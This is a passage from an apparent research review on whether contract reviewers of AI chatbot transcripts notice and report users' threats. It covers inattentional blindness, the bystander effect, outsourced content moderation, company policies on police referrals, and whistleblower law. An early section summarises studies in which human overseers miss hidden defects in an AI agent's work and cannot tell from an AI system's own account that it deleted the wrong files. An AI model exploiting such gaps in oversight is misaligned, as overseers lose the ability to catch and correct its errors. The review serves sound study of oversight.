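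People can therefore read every line in order and still miss something. A sentence in the same style as the surrounding text was much easier to miss than an absurd one, so a reviewer who would notice a rant may miss a threat written in an ordinary tone. Some physicians may have seen the sentence and not bothered to mark it, so the true noticing rates may be higher. Only one said they would contact the radiology department, but a stray sentence about healthy eyes gave the physicians little reason to.

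Whether a reviewer notices a threat may depend on where it appears in the transcript. Project Lily's contractors have to summarise what the user wants, so the latest prompt is central to their task, like the suture in the surgical video. Earlier messages and the summary of the user's "memories" are less central. A threat in the latest prompt might therefore be hard to miss, but reviewers could easily overlook one 20 messages earlier.

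Several recent studies had people check the work of AI systems, but none of them compares narrow with open instructions:

- *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing an AI agent that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected outputs without producing the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.
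- *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People who read the usual wordy record of its steps missed small errors with large consequences.
- In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed messages to patients that an AI had drafted. They caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors and omissions, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

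These people missed faults they were supposed to check for. Someone reading an agent's log for another purpose would probably do no better.

What reviewers are shown can also make a problem impossible to notice. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), nine non-experts judged from an AI system's text alone whether it had followed instructions about how to work. Their majority verdict was wrong in all 15 sessions where the system had complied. An automated check of the tool-call logs, which record what the system did, was at least 95 percent accurate. A reviewer who sees only the system's own account of its work has little chance of spotting that it deleted the wrong files, however broad the reviewer's remit.

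*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied oversight of AI through artificial checking tasks. People may behave differently in an hour-long laboratory task than over months of contract work. Radiologists are in some ways better placed than other monitors to catch problems outside their task. According to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, they train to detect incidental findings (problems other than the one that prompted the scan), usually have to report them, and may face a malpractice suit if they don't. A freelancer rating chatbot replies may have no such training or duty. However, the radiologists in the nodule study knew that their mistakes wouldn't harm any patient, so they might have looked less carefully than they would at work.

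Time on the job should affect inattentional blindness and misses caused by rarity differently. Hults and colleagues explain that researchers can test inattentional blindness only once per person, because someone who has met one surprise starts watching for others. A reviewer who has come across a real threat may likewise be more alert afterwards. The nine months of mammograms suggest that the effect of rarity doesn't wear off with time.

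Many reviewers may never have that first encounter. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 contains a serious threat and a reviewer reads 40 conversations a day (both figures are invented). Over a three-month contract of 60 working days, each reviewer would read 2,400 conversations, and about 79 percent of reviewers would finish without seeing a threat they could learn from.

### Noticing and staying silent

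People who notice an emergency may still leave it to somebody else. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put each student alone in a room to discuss college life over an intercom. The other voices were all recordings. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his next turn he began to choke and beg for help. The researchers varied how many other people the student believed were listening.

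*Diffusion of responsibility* is the tendency to feel less responsible when others are present. The third column of the table shows this effect. The last column applies Darley and Latané's formula for the chance that at least one of n listeners helps, 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is the chance that each listener helps.

| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Reported before the victim fell silent | Chance of at least one report if all the listeners were real |
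|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 84% |

If all five listeners had been real, the victim would have been almost exactly as likely to get help as with a single listener, though help would have come later. But only one was real, so the victim's chance was 31 percent. A contractor who assumes that a classifier or a safety team has already seen a conversation could be in the same position as those students if nobody else has seen it.

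Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands, and they often asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Students in the larger groups said that they had been aware of the others but that this had not affected what they did. The reporting rates show that it did, which is a reason to be cautious about interviews in which reviewers explain why they stayed silent.

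In one variation, five students believed that the other listener was a premedical student with experience in emergency wards, and all five reported the seizure in time. Five people are too few to establish much, but the result doesn't support the idea that people hold back when an expert is present, as a reviewer might when thinking "the safety team handles that". Reporting was also easy in this experiment, because an assistant was sitting at the end of the corridor. A reviewer may have nobody obvious to tell, and may be reading about something that happened days ago.

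Later work has largely upheld the finding. Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect* summarises a 1981 analysis in which people helped more often alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75 percent of people helped when alone, compared with less than 53 percent in groups. The New York murder that prompted the research may have been misreported, but the experimental results don't depend on the accuracy of those reports.

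The bystander effect weakens or disappears when the danger is obvious. Fischer and colleagues staged a scene in which a man became violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50 percent of people who were alone went to help, against 6 percent of those with another person present, according to The Psychologist. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44 and 40 percent. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a later meta-analysis in which the effect did not hold for violent or dangerous emergencies, and an analysis of security footage from three countries in which somebody intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. The existence of a safety team should therefore matter more to a reviewer when a threat could be a joke or fiction than when it is plain.

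Those bystanders could see a victim. Survey experiments about calling the police are closer to a reviewer's decision, but their results conflict. In *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, a Spanish study of more than 1,500 people, those who imagined other witnesses thought a bystander slightly less responsible but were not significantly less willing to call the police. In *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*, people were more likely to say they would call when they imagined being the only witness. Both studies measured intentions, and saying you would call the police is easier than interrupting paid work to do it.

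## Ethnographies of outsourced moderation and data work

A reviewer who decides to raise a concern usually has to start with someone at the vendor, and the client may hear of it only if that person passes it on. Ethnographers watch people at work and interview them at length, so they can learn whom a worker asks and what happens to the question, which a laboratory experiment can't reveal. But none of the researchers discussed here counted how many concerns workers had and how many they passed on, so their work can show where a concern may get lost but not how often that happens.

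Most of these ethnographies cover social media moderators or people who label data for AI systems. Moderators are hired to find harmful material, so a vendor that loses track of their doubts would probably do no better at tracking the doubts of someone hired to score a chatbot's tone.

### Working to the client's categories

The Social Science Research Council describes *Behind the Screen* (2019), by the UCLA scholar Sarah Roberts, as the first extensive ethnography of commercial moderation. Roberts interviewed workers from Silicon Valley to the Philippines, at both small specialist firms and major platforms. At a large platform she calls MegaTech, contractors checked videos for violence, pornography, harassment and hate speech. One of them, Max Breen, reviewed a great deal of violent footage from the Arab Spring.

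People were using MegaTech to draw attention to war crimes, so a single video could both break the rule on violence and be evidence of a crime. According to LSE's *Book Review* (2019), decisions about whether to show such footage usually followed current American foreign policy. MegaTech asked whether the public should see a video, so a moderator who thought an investigator should see it would have been raising a different question.

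People who label data for AI also work to categories that someone else has chosen. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) reports on several weeks of fieldwork at two companies whose staff label images. Miceli and colleagues found that the annotators' interpretations depended heavily on the interests and priorities of people above them, whereas earlier researchers had mostly blamed biased labels on the annotators' own opinions. The people above them imposed arbitrary categories, which the annotators largely took for granted.

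In a later, larger study, *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Posada examined three labelling platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing firm in Argentina. They analysed 210 instruction documents, conducted 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients, and observed the work as participants. They found that the instructions reproduced the client's view of the world, and that insecure, badly paid work made people obey the instructions. The Argentine firm practises "impact sourcing", which *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) describes as giving disadvantaged people jobs labelling data for foreign AI producers. Managers at such a firm may have an honourable reason not to ask the client awkward questions, since these workers' jobs depend on the contract.

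The two studies suggest different reasons why workers stay silent. A worker who takes the categories for granted may not see that anything is missing, and so wouldn't use a hotline. A worker who sees the problem but depends on the job might use one if it were safe. In the five-step chain from transcript to action, the first worker fails to judge the matter reportable and the second fails to report it.

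Annotators often have good reason to defer to clients over labels, though, because a client knows better what its system needs to learn. An annotator who accepts an odd category for a picture also won't necessarily ignore a plan to kill somebody.

### Where questions stop

*Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a report for New York University's Stern School of Business, describes the work of Valera Zaicev, who moderated Facebook posts in Dublin for the vendor CPL from 2016 to 2018. In his first year Zaicev, who speaks Russian, worked in Facebook's own building on posts from the former Soviet republics. He talked every day with full-time Facebook employees who knew the region and could guide him. Then he had to move to a building CPL ran, about two miles away.

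In the new building he could ask only CPL's team leaders and trainers, who he said knew no more than the moderators and sometimes less. They didn't recognise the slurs, the political tensions or the names of terrorist organisations, so they would have been unable to answer a question about a militia's name. Barrett's account doesn't suggest that CPL forbade questions.

*Content moderation* (Gebrekidan, 2024) describes a longer chain in Nairobi. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan moderated Facebook posts there for the vendor Sama from March 2021 until Sama laid off 260 moderators in January 2023. She later joined the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers investigate their own workplaces. Her paper draws on her own experience and on interviews and questionnaires with more than 15 people, mostly former colleagues.

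Each language team at Sama had one subject expert and one quality analyst. These two received policy changes from a group in Dublin, whose members the moderators couldn't identify, and passed them on to the rest of the team. Moderators could raise doubts at a meeting every two weeks, but its purpose was to settle how to label posts they had disagreed about. Gebrekidan describes no regular way for moderators to send their conclusions back to Dublin, though she may have had no reason to mention one, since her main subject is the harm to moderators' mental health.

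Freelancers may not even have a team leader. For *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) held individual design sessions with 15 task creators, 11 crowdworkers and 3 representatives of crowdwork platforms on how to warn workers about disturbing AI tasks. Workers on the platform Prolific can report a task for review. Toloka, another platform, has reportedly removed some tasks after complaints, but Qian and colleagues regard such interventions as exceptions. These complaints concern a task's effect on the worker, so a freelancer worried about a person in the material would be using the channel for a different purpose.

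### Vendor managers and the client's visitors

When the client sends someone to visit, reviewers sometimes have a chance to bypass the vendor. For *Beyond Content Exposure* (2026), Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues surveyed 134 current and former moderators across Africa, most of whom had worked on TikTok or Facebook, and interviewed 15 of them. Interviewees said that vendors chose quiet employees to meet the client's representatives. A former TikTok moderator recalled that a project manager would follow the visitor, even to the toilet, so that nobody could speak to him alone.

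Another moderator did tell the client's representatives about his concerns, but he said that nothing changed, so reaching the client doesn't guarantee action.

The view from the client's side is similar. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) ran six online workshops in June and July 2022 with 33 people who worked on moderation at technology companies, universities and civil society groups. She concludes that outsourcing creates "extreme siloing", in which closely related teams have little contact. A data scientist at Google who had worked at Facebook said that companies keep contractors "partitioned off", where other employees can't see what they do. A researcher from outside the industry said that moderators notice all the trends but don't feel they have a voice.

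Roberts, one of the participants, said that vendors' employees don't seem free to speak to visitors, perhaps because of pressure from management. She also thought that many couldn't have answered well anyway, because each sees such a small piece of the work that they may not understand what the visitor wants to know.

Blackwell acknowledges that outsourced workers are largely missing from her study, and she began recruiting in the industry with people she already knew. Her participants were therefore mostly describing how other people stayed silent. But their account agrees with that of the African moderators, who worked for the vendors, and the two groups had little reason to coordinate their stories.

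Arun Chandra, the Facebook vice president in charge of outsourced operations, disagreed. He told Barrett that on site visits he talks to moderators out of their bosses' hearing, and that they express pride rather than complaints. Chandra could be sincere and still hear few complaints if the vendor has chosen whom he meets or if moderators doubt that he will keep their names to himself. But Barrett's witnesses weren't neutral. Of the five former moderators he quotes by name, two were suing over their work and two were considering it. Visiting a site and talking to current moderators would have been the obvious way to check, but Facebook declined Barrett's requests to do so.

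Roberts told Barrett that outsourcing gives companies "plausible deniability", while Chandra said companies use it for round-the-clock coverage in dozens of languages. Interviews with moderators can't establish what executives intended, but a worker's question stalls at the same point whichever explanation is right.

### When disagreement counts as an error

Barrett reports that Facebook generally set a target of 98 percent accuracy for its moderation sites. A quality auditor at the vendor checked both a moderator's decision and the reason the moderator had picked from a long drop-down menu, so removing the right post for the "wrong" reason counted as an error. Christopher Gray and Sean Burke, who both worked for CPL in Dublin, say the company told them they were losing their jobs because their scores had slipped to the mid-90s. A moderator at 98 percent would fall into that range after three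 more disagreements with the auditor in every hundred audited posts.

Gray once saw a picture of a baby with closed eyes and limp arms, and an adult's foot pressing down on its chest. He thought it showed a violent death and deleted it. The auditor thought there was too little evidence that the baby was dead. They argued at length, the auditor marked Gray's decision incorrect, and the picture went back up.

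The auditor may have been right that nobody could tell whether the baby was alive. But if it was, the matter was more urgent, because the child might still have been in danger. The two men were arguing over whether the picture fitted a category. Barrett doesn't report either of them asking anyone to find out who the child was. Other staff may have done so without Gray's knowledge, but the recorded result was a mark against Gray, who was the more alarmed of the two.

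Moderators constantly contested such marks, and called this "getting your points back". Clifford Jeudy, who worked for the vendor Cognizant in Tampa, Florida, estimates that he had two-thirds of his errors overturned. A colleague remembers loud arguments and an occasional fist fight. This is some evidence that outsourced workers aren't too frightened to disagree, but the channel they had for it existed to correct their scores.

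Measurement can also use up time that a reviewer might spend on a report. A TikTok moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that he sometimes finished his allotted videos well before the hour was over. The vendor tracked how much of his time he spent in the system and sent warnings when the figure fell too low, so he had to keep refreshing an empty queue for the ten minutes that a careful report might take.

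### Knowledge with no place on the form

On Gray's first queue, which contained suspected pornography, a moderator could click "ignore", "delete" or "disturbing". Such a form is quick to fill in and easy to audit. But a reviewer who recognises a village in a video, or knows that a harmless-looking word is a local insult, can use that knowledge only to choose a button and can't pass it on through the form.

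The client's own rules may not draw on it either. Roberts writes, in a passage that getAbstract quotes, that MegaTech had users all over the world but developed its policies in the "racially monochromatic" setting of Silicon Valley. A participant in Blackwell's workshops described a further loss, which she called "the gap between policy and protocol". A policy team writes down what it wants to prevent, and someone has to turn that into steps that thousands of reviewers can follow consistently. The steps can miss part of what the policy team meant. A reviewer who notices the difference would be useful to the policy team, but has to ignore it to follow the instructions.

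Moderators with local knowledge can still disagree. Sama put about 38 Amharic and Tigrinya speakers in one team while Ethiopia was at war in Tigray, and many of them belonged to communities on opposing sides. Gebrekidan reports that their fortnightly meetings turned into fights over what counted as hate speech, and that Sama's managers couldn't resolve them. Fixed categories set outside the team have an obvious appeal in this situation.

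Reviewers may also never learn what happens after they submit a form. A Kenyan moderator, herself a mother, told Gebrekidan about videos of men raping small children. She said she could only watch, process the item and carry on, and that the same videos kept coming back. Facebook may have reported these crimes to the police, but she would not have learned of it through her work, and each returning video gave her another reason to think that nobody had acted.

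### Myanmar and Ethiopia

Facebook's failures in Myanmar and Ethiopia are often cited as examples of what outsourcing does to moderation. They involve at least two separate problems: too few people could read the posts, and the response to those who had read them was poor.

In March 2018, United Nations investigators said Facebook had played a "determining role" in the ethnic cleansing of Myanmar's Rohingya Muslims, in which as many as 10,000 people died and more than 700,000 fled. Barrett reports that Facebook had no more than a few Burmese-speaking moderators at the time, all working for vendors outside the country. Most of the propaganda can't have reached a reviewer who understood it, so giving reviewers a better way to raise concerns would have made little difference. Facebook says vendors have since hired more than 100 Burmese-speaking moderators.

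Local civil society groups in Myanmar did read the posts and warned Facebook of the danger, but Facebook at first didn't heed them. These groups weren't reviewers and didn't work for a vendor, so outsourced moderation can't explain why Facebook ignored their warnings.

In 2019 the campaign group Avaaz sent Facebook 213 posts from the Indian state of Assam, many of them attacking Bengali Muslims, which it considered the clearest cases of hate speech it had found. Facebook removed 96, or 45 percent. Avaaz chose the posts and judged them by its own standards, so Facebook may have had grounds for keeping some. Still, Facebook left most of them up even though they were reported directly by an organisation that could speak publicly. Avaaz said that Assamese speakers had found the posts easily, while Facebook's team had detected none of them beforehand.

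Barrett's Ethiopian cases are mostly about a shortage of moderators. In June 2019 an army general called the Amhara people to arms in a Facebook video, and a failed coup followed. That October an opposition politician, Jawar Mohammed, posted that the authorities were plotting against his life. His supporters rallied, and about 86 people died in the violence that followed. Barrett concedes that Facebook may have had no immediate basis for blocking Jawar's post, but he argues that moderators acting quickly could have removed later posts that encouraged the fighting. He doesn't describe a moderator who saw either danger coming and couldn't get a warning through.

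Gebrekidan reports that Sama was hiring its first eight Tigrinya speakers when she joined in March 2021, four months after the war in Tigray began. It hired twelve more, and one Eritrean, in 2022. Sama therefore had no Tigrinya team during the first four months of the war, so its managers could not have ignored concerns from one.

### Speaking up anyway

Sama's moderators organised despite the risks. In 2020 one of them, who had come from South Africa for the job, emailed the company to ask for better pay and conditions. When it didn't answer, he tried to start a strike, and Sama dismissed him. Moderators later talked to *TIME* magazine, which published an article about their treatment. Sama then warned staff at a meeting not to give interviews, and dismissed some workers it saw as a threat, according to Gebrekidan. It also raised monthly pay from 40,000 to 60,000 Kenyan shillings.

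More than 150 moderators later founded an African union. Former Sama moderators went to court, arguing that Sama and Meta laid them off for trying to unionise. One moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that employers in the industry wouldn't hire somebody who had sued, so workers who spoke up could lose future jobs as well as their current one.

These workers were evidently willing to take large risks. The flagging condition given earlier helps explain why they might do so over pay but stay silent about a user. A pay rise of 20,000 shillings a month goes to the person who complained and to all their colleagues, who can share the risk of complaining. A reviewer who warns about a stranger gains no money and usually has to act alone. Moderators who have seen colleagues lose their jobs for speaking up may also expect trouble over such a warning.

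Some workers raised concerns less openly. A former TikTok moderator gave his counsellor a message about work permits. The counsellor passed it to the head of the wellness department, who had to pass it further up. The moderator was still waiting for an answer, and he thought counsellors too were careful about what they said to management. Other interviewees had stopped confiding in counsellors because what they said reached their managers.

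People who know someone at the company have much better informal routes for escalating problems. One of Blackwell's participants had seen at least two start-ups make their first real moderation decisions because somebody knew an engineer or executive there. Two others, drawing a map of how moderation works, included "random issues encountered by friends of the C-suite" among the matters that get priority. An executive's friend can therefore get a bad post reviewed by sending a text message, while a moderator in Nairobi who has seen hundreds of similar posts would first need to get past a quality analyst.

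### Whether employees do better

Roberts, Wood and Eadon, in *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything* (2023), provide the most useful comparison. In late 2020 they interviewed 19 of the about 40 people on the in-house moderation team at a chat platform they call FanBase. Moderators could raise any doubtful case in a shared chat room, and they sought a colleague's agreement before deleting a very large group. New staff said asking questions was normal.

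FanBase's moderators also helped to make the rules. After the 2020 US election, the team debated for an hour or two whether to act against users spreading false claims about it. They reached no firm conclusion but warned some of the users. Roberts and colleagues regard the discussion as a first attempt at a company-wide policy on misinformation. At Sama, such a question would have gone to a calibration meeting about how to apply a policy from Dublin.

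Yet far-right extremists had used FanBase to plan a violent event a few years earlier. Roberts and colleagues suggest that FanBase missed it partly because the company was so small. It set up its counter-extremism team only afterwards. In-house staff and a friendly culture might have helped the company deal with dangers that someone had already noticed, but it would still have needed people to look for them.

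Employees can also have trouble getting executives to listen. A former manager at TikTok told Blackwell that communication "comes top-down" and that engineers and policy staff find it very hard to convince chief executives of anything they have learned from below. A former product manager at Facebook and Twitter recalled foreign governments asking for the removal of "fake accounts" that were in fact real accounts critical of them. Staff knew the accounts were real and had access to the people in charge, but those leaders made the decision and sometimes told staff to comply.

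It is also hard to separate the effect of direct employment from that of workload. The table compares FanBase with Zaicev's two workplaces and Sama. The time per item for Sama is the fixed limit that moderators described. For the other workplaces, it is an eight-hour day or a 40-hour week divided by the number of items, with no allowance for breaks.

| Workplace | Employer | Workload | Time per item | Whom a reviewer could ask |
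|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's building, Dublin | Vendor | 60–80 items a day | 6–8 minutes | Facebook employees who knew the region |
| CPL's building, Dublin | Vendor | 350 items a day | 82 seconds | Team leaders who knew no more than the moderators |
| Sama, Nairobi | Vendor | Continuous queue | 50 seconds | One subject expert and one quality analyst per language |
| FanBase, United States | The platform itself | 500 items a week | About 5 minutes | Any colleague, and managers during office hours |

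Zaicev's first year resembles FanBase more than his later job for the same vendor. Reviewers who had several minutes for each item also had knowledgeable people to ask, regardless of who employed the reviewers. Barrett recommends that platforms hire their moderators directly, which might well give moderators both the time and the people to ask. But a client could also give a vendor's staff more time and let them talk to its specialists, as Facebook apparently did in Dublin for a year.

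One man's memories and one unusual company can't establish which of these factors matters most. FanBase also paid its moderators about $90,000 a year on average, and Zaicev lost his time and his expert contacts in the same move. A fair test would give employees and vendor staff the same material, workload and contacts, then count the concerns each group raised.

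## Escalation policies, confidentiality clauses and legal protection

A reviewer who has time to raise a concern and someone to raise it with still needs to know whether the rules allow it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all publish conditions under which they may give a user's data to the police, but those conditions apply to the company and don't cover what a contractor who rates replies should do about a threat. Reviewer guidelines and vendor contracts might cover this, but they are mostly private.

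### Who can refer a user to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the fullest account of a company's procedure. Automated systems flag possible signs of danger, and "trained personnel" read the flagged material and the surrounding conversation. They can dismiss the case, act against the account or ask for a closer review. Cases that suggest serious harm go to investigators, who assess the risk using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others.

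Every case in that account starts with a flag, and OpenAI describes only flags that come from software. It doesn't say whether a Project Lily contractor could send something to the same investigators, or whether the trained personnel are employees or a vendor's staff.

In August 2025, OpenAI still reserved referrals for an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", in wording that Al-Sibai quoted on the news site Futurism. It later loosened its criteria, having banned a future mass shooter's account in 2025 without telling the police. The current criteria allow for users who never mention a target, a method or a time. This should help when a user drops hints over several messages, but only once a case has reached the investigators.

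OpenAI also plans to have fewer people reading chats for safety. *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), by OpenAI's security chief, describes future automated systems that would pass only "serious misuse and critical risks" to a "small, highly vetted team". CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that OpenAI has since announced a way to run safety checks for business customers without keeping their prompts. Such plans give users more privacy but leave fewer people to notice what the software misses.

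Anthropic gives itself broader permission to share data and publishes less about its procedure. According to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), the company's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, lets it share data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The harm doesn't have to be imminent or physical. The July 2026 version, which ConductAtlas reproduces, also allowed outside service providers to help investigate safety issues and breaches of the usage policy. Vendors' staff could therefore have read flagged chats, though the clause doesn't establish that any did.

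Anthropic made a stricter promise to some business customers in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). It limited human review of their stored conversations to a "small set of approved reviewers" and promised to log every access in a form that reviewers can't alter. The log protects customers from snooping, but it might also discourage a conscientious reviewer from opening a second conversation to check a concern. Anthropic dropped the storage requirement behind this policy in September.

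Google is the clearest about its use of vendors. Google (2026) tells users of its Gemini chatbot that the people who review their data include "trained reviewers from our service providers". According to the notice that ConductAtlas quotes, these reviewers assess whether Gemini's responses were "low-quality, inaccurate, or harmful". A reviewer could presumably mark a reply as harmful because it helped someone plan a crime, and that mark might improve the next version of Gemini without anyone investigating the user.

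Meta's *Law enforcement* lists emergencies in which the company may give information to officials, and ConductAtlas quotes a similar clause in the terms for Meta's Llama API. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, Meta promises that people will handle the most complex and high-stakes decisions but doesn't specify who will employ them.

| Company | Matters it names | Condition for giving data to the police | Vendors' staff |
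|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Threats, violence, terrorism, weapons, harassment and other illicit activity | "Imminent and credible risk" of harm to others | Not mentioned for flagged consumer chats |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to people or property, fraud, child sexual abuse | "Reasonably necessary" to prevent the harm | Could help investigate under the July 2026 version |
| Google | Harmful replies, in its notice about reviewers | General privacy policy allows disclosure to protect users or the public | Named among the reviewers |
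| Meta | Immediate risk of harm, suicide, missing children, fraud | "Death or imminent bodily harm" in the Llama API terms | Contractors improve training data; enforcement role unspecified |

Separate rules apply when the police ask for data first. OpenAI (2026) requires a legal order such as a warrant unless there is a danger of death or serious physical injury, and Anthropic makes a similar exception for imminent physical harm or death. So Anthropic may volunteer data to prevent serious damage to property, but its policy is to refuse an officer who asks for the same data without a warrant.

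Anthropic's published policy permits it to report users to law enforcement, and it has done so at least twice. Constantin describes a woman in Florida who allegedly told Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Software flagged the messages, a human review team reported them, and deputies arrested her. In August, a user in San Francisco said he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, notes that the messages came on a Friday afternoon and that Anthropic told the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man said he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him.

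Brinsa complains that Anthropic doesn't disclose in its policies who makes these decisions, how quickly, what threshold they use, or what happens to conversations below it. We can't tell from two referrals how cautious the company is without knowing how many cases its reviewers dismissed. Both referrals also involved explicit threats with guns, which a safety team is employed to find, so they don't show how Anthropic treats a concern from someone hired for a different job.

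### Closed and open lists

The policies differ in whether they list particular dangers or describe a level of seriousness, and a reviewer's instructions can differ in the same way. On a *closed list*, a reviewer may escalate a transcript only if it fits one of the named categories. An *open list* adds an entry such as "anything else serious". If C is the set of transcripts that fit a named category, s(x) is the reviewer's own estimate of how serious transcript x is, and τ is the level at which the reviewer thinks somebody should look, the two rules are

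closed: escalate x if x ∈ C

open: escalate x if x ∈ C or s(x) ≥ τ

In an invented transcript, a man asks a chatbot to polish a letter in his mother's name telling her bank to give him control of her savings. Earlier, he mentioned that she is 81 and won't remember signing it, that he keeps her phone in his car, and that he has told her friends she is too ill for visitors. He may be isolating her and stealing her money, or he may be an exhausted carer trying to keep fraudsters and infections away from her.

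Suppose the reviewer's closed list covers violence, self-harm, child sexual abuse, terrorism and cyberattacks. The reviewer finds that none fits and goes back to judging whether the letter is too formal. With an open list, the reviewer can describe the phone and the visitors in two sentences and escalate the case. An investigator who can see the rest of the account might then find months of questions about dementia care, or about gambling debts.

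Even if the investigator finds gambling debts, OpenAI might ban the man without calling the police, because the harm is mostly financial and there may be no sign of danger to the mother's life. Anthropic's wording covers serious harm to property, so it would allow a referral to the police. The open list gets the case to somebody who can find out more, and what happens next depends on the company's threshold.

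The open entry also produces more harmless flags. As an invented example, suppose that 100,000 transcripts produce 50 flags on the closed list, ten of them about real dangers, and that the open entry adds 400 flags, eight of them real. At 15 minutes each, the extra flags take 100 hours to review, or 12.5 hours for every further danger found. That time is well spent if the dangers are planned killings. But the share of flags that are real falls from 20 percent to 4 percent, and investigators who see mostly false alarms may start to miss the real ones, as the radiologists did when cancers were rare.

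Reviewers will also disagree about τ. One will flag the letter, another will consider it a family matter, and an auditor would struggle to mark either wrong. A manager who needs consistent decisions therefore has good reason to prefer the closed list. An open entry may also do little to help reviewers notice problems because, unlike the radiologists' checklist, it doesn't specify what to look for.

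Anthropic's "serious harm" clause is open in this sense, and so is OpenAI's November 2025 description of critical risks, which introduces its examples with "such as". But these are permissions for the company, and they help a contractor only if someone has added a matching entry to the guide or the work tool. Neither company publishes what its raters' guides and tools contain.

### What confidentiality terms forbid

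The agreement Project Lily's contractors sign isn't public. OpenAI says only that the people who review flagged chats work under confidentiality and data protection requirements. Meta told Fortune that any "unauthorized sharing or misuse of personal information" breaks its data policies, whichever project a contractor works on. Such agreements often forbid reviewers even to name the client.

A confidentiality clause shouldn't normally prevent a reviewer from reporting a concern to a supervisor at the vendor, because the information stays inside the project. But if the contract allows reviewers to discuss tasks only with their team leader, even an email to the client's safety team could count as unauthorised sharing, although the client owns the data. A reviewer can't easily check whether the email is allowed without revealing what it would be about.

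American law gives some protection to people who report concerns outside their company. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, nobody is liable under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Act requires employers to mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements, and it counts contractors and consultants as employees for this purpose. An employer that leaves the notice out can't claim extra damages or legal fees under the Act from the person who should have received it.

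The immunity covers only trade secrets, and a stranger's threat to his former wife is very unlikely to be one. The vendor could still allege that the reviewer breached the contract or the user's privacy. American courts are generally reluctant to enforce an agreement that stops someone from reporting a crime to the police, so the reviewer might well win. But a freelance reviewer who wins two years later has still gone without work in the meantime. Copying the whole transcript to a personal computer would be much harder to defend than describing the threat to a police officer.

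Going to the police may achieve little. Without a username, a Lily reviewer could tell them little more than that an unknown man seems to be planning to attack an unknown woman, and the police would have to ask OpenAI who he is. For ordinary requests, OpenAI requires enough information to identify the account unambiguously. In an emergency, the officer has to explain the danger, why there is no time for a warrant, and how the data would avert the harm. An internal flag could be much faster if OpenAI can trace the account.

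### Whistleblower laws

Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report wrongdoing or danger within an organisation. A reviewer who reports a violent user is reporting a customer, so these laws often don't apply. They matter more when the concern is about the company, for example that an AI agent keeps causing damage or that a client ignores the threats its reviewers report.

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 gives the broadest protection of the three measures compared here. It protects employees, the self-employed, and anyone who works under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors or suppliers. A moderator at a Dublin vendor and a freelancer in Lyon can therefore both qualify. The report must concern a breach of EU law in a field the Directive covers, such as data protection or product safety, and the person reporting must have reasonable grounds to believe the information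 is true.

Someone who meets these conditions and uses the proper channels doesn't violate a confidentiality agreement by reporting, as long as they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. A contract can't waive this protection. The Directive also counts ending a freelancer's service contract early, or failing to renew a temporary employment contract, as possible forms of retaliation.

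Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the Directive to breaches of that Act from 2 August 2026. The AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A reviewer who reads many chats in which a companion bot presses confused elderly users for money could reasonably suspect a breach. The case of the man with the letter to the bank is different, because he seems to be exploiting someone himself, rather than the AI system doing so.

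The Directive still leaves a gap for outsourced reviewers. A private company with 50 or more workers must set up an internal reporting channel for its own workers, but it may choose whether to open the channel to freelancers and vendors' staff. A vendor's employee may therefore have a right to use the vendor's channel but not the client's. Freelancers and vendors' staff can report to a public authority instead.

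California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is much narrower. It forbids developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects their reports only if they concern a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, which broadly means a risk of one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

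Someone on a developer's own staff who checks agent logs for dangerous behaviour might qualify for protection. A freelancer who scores ChatGPT's tone would not, and neither would a vendor's employee in the same job, because their duties don't include assessing such risks. Legislators seem to have left out contractors deliberately, since SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted contractors and subcontractors who worked on critical risks as employees.

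Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect independent contractors as well as employees, and would cover reports of security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and failures to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety from AI. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

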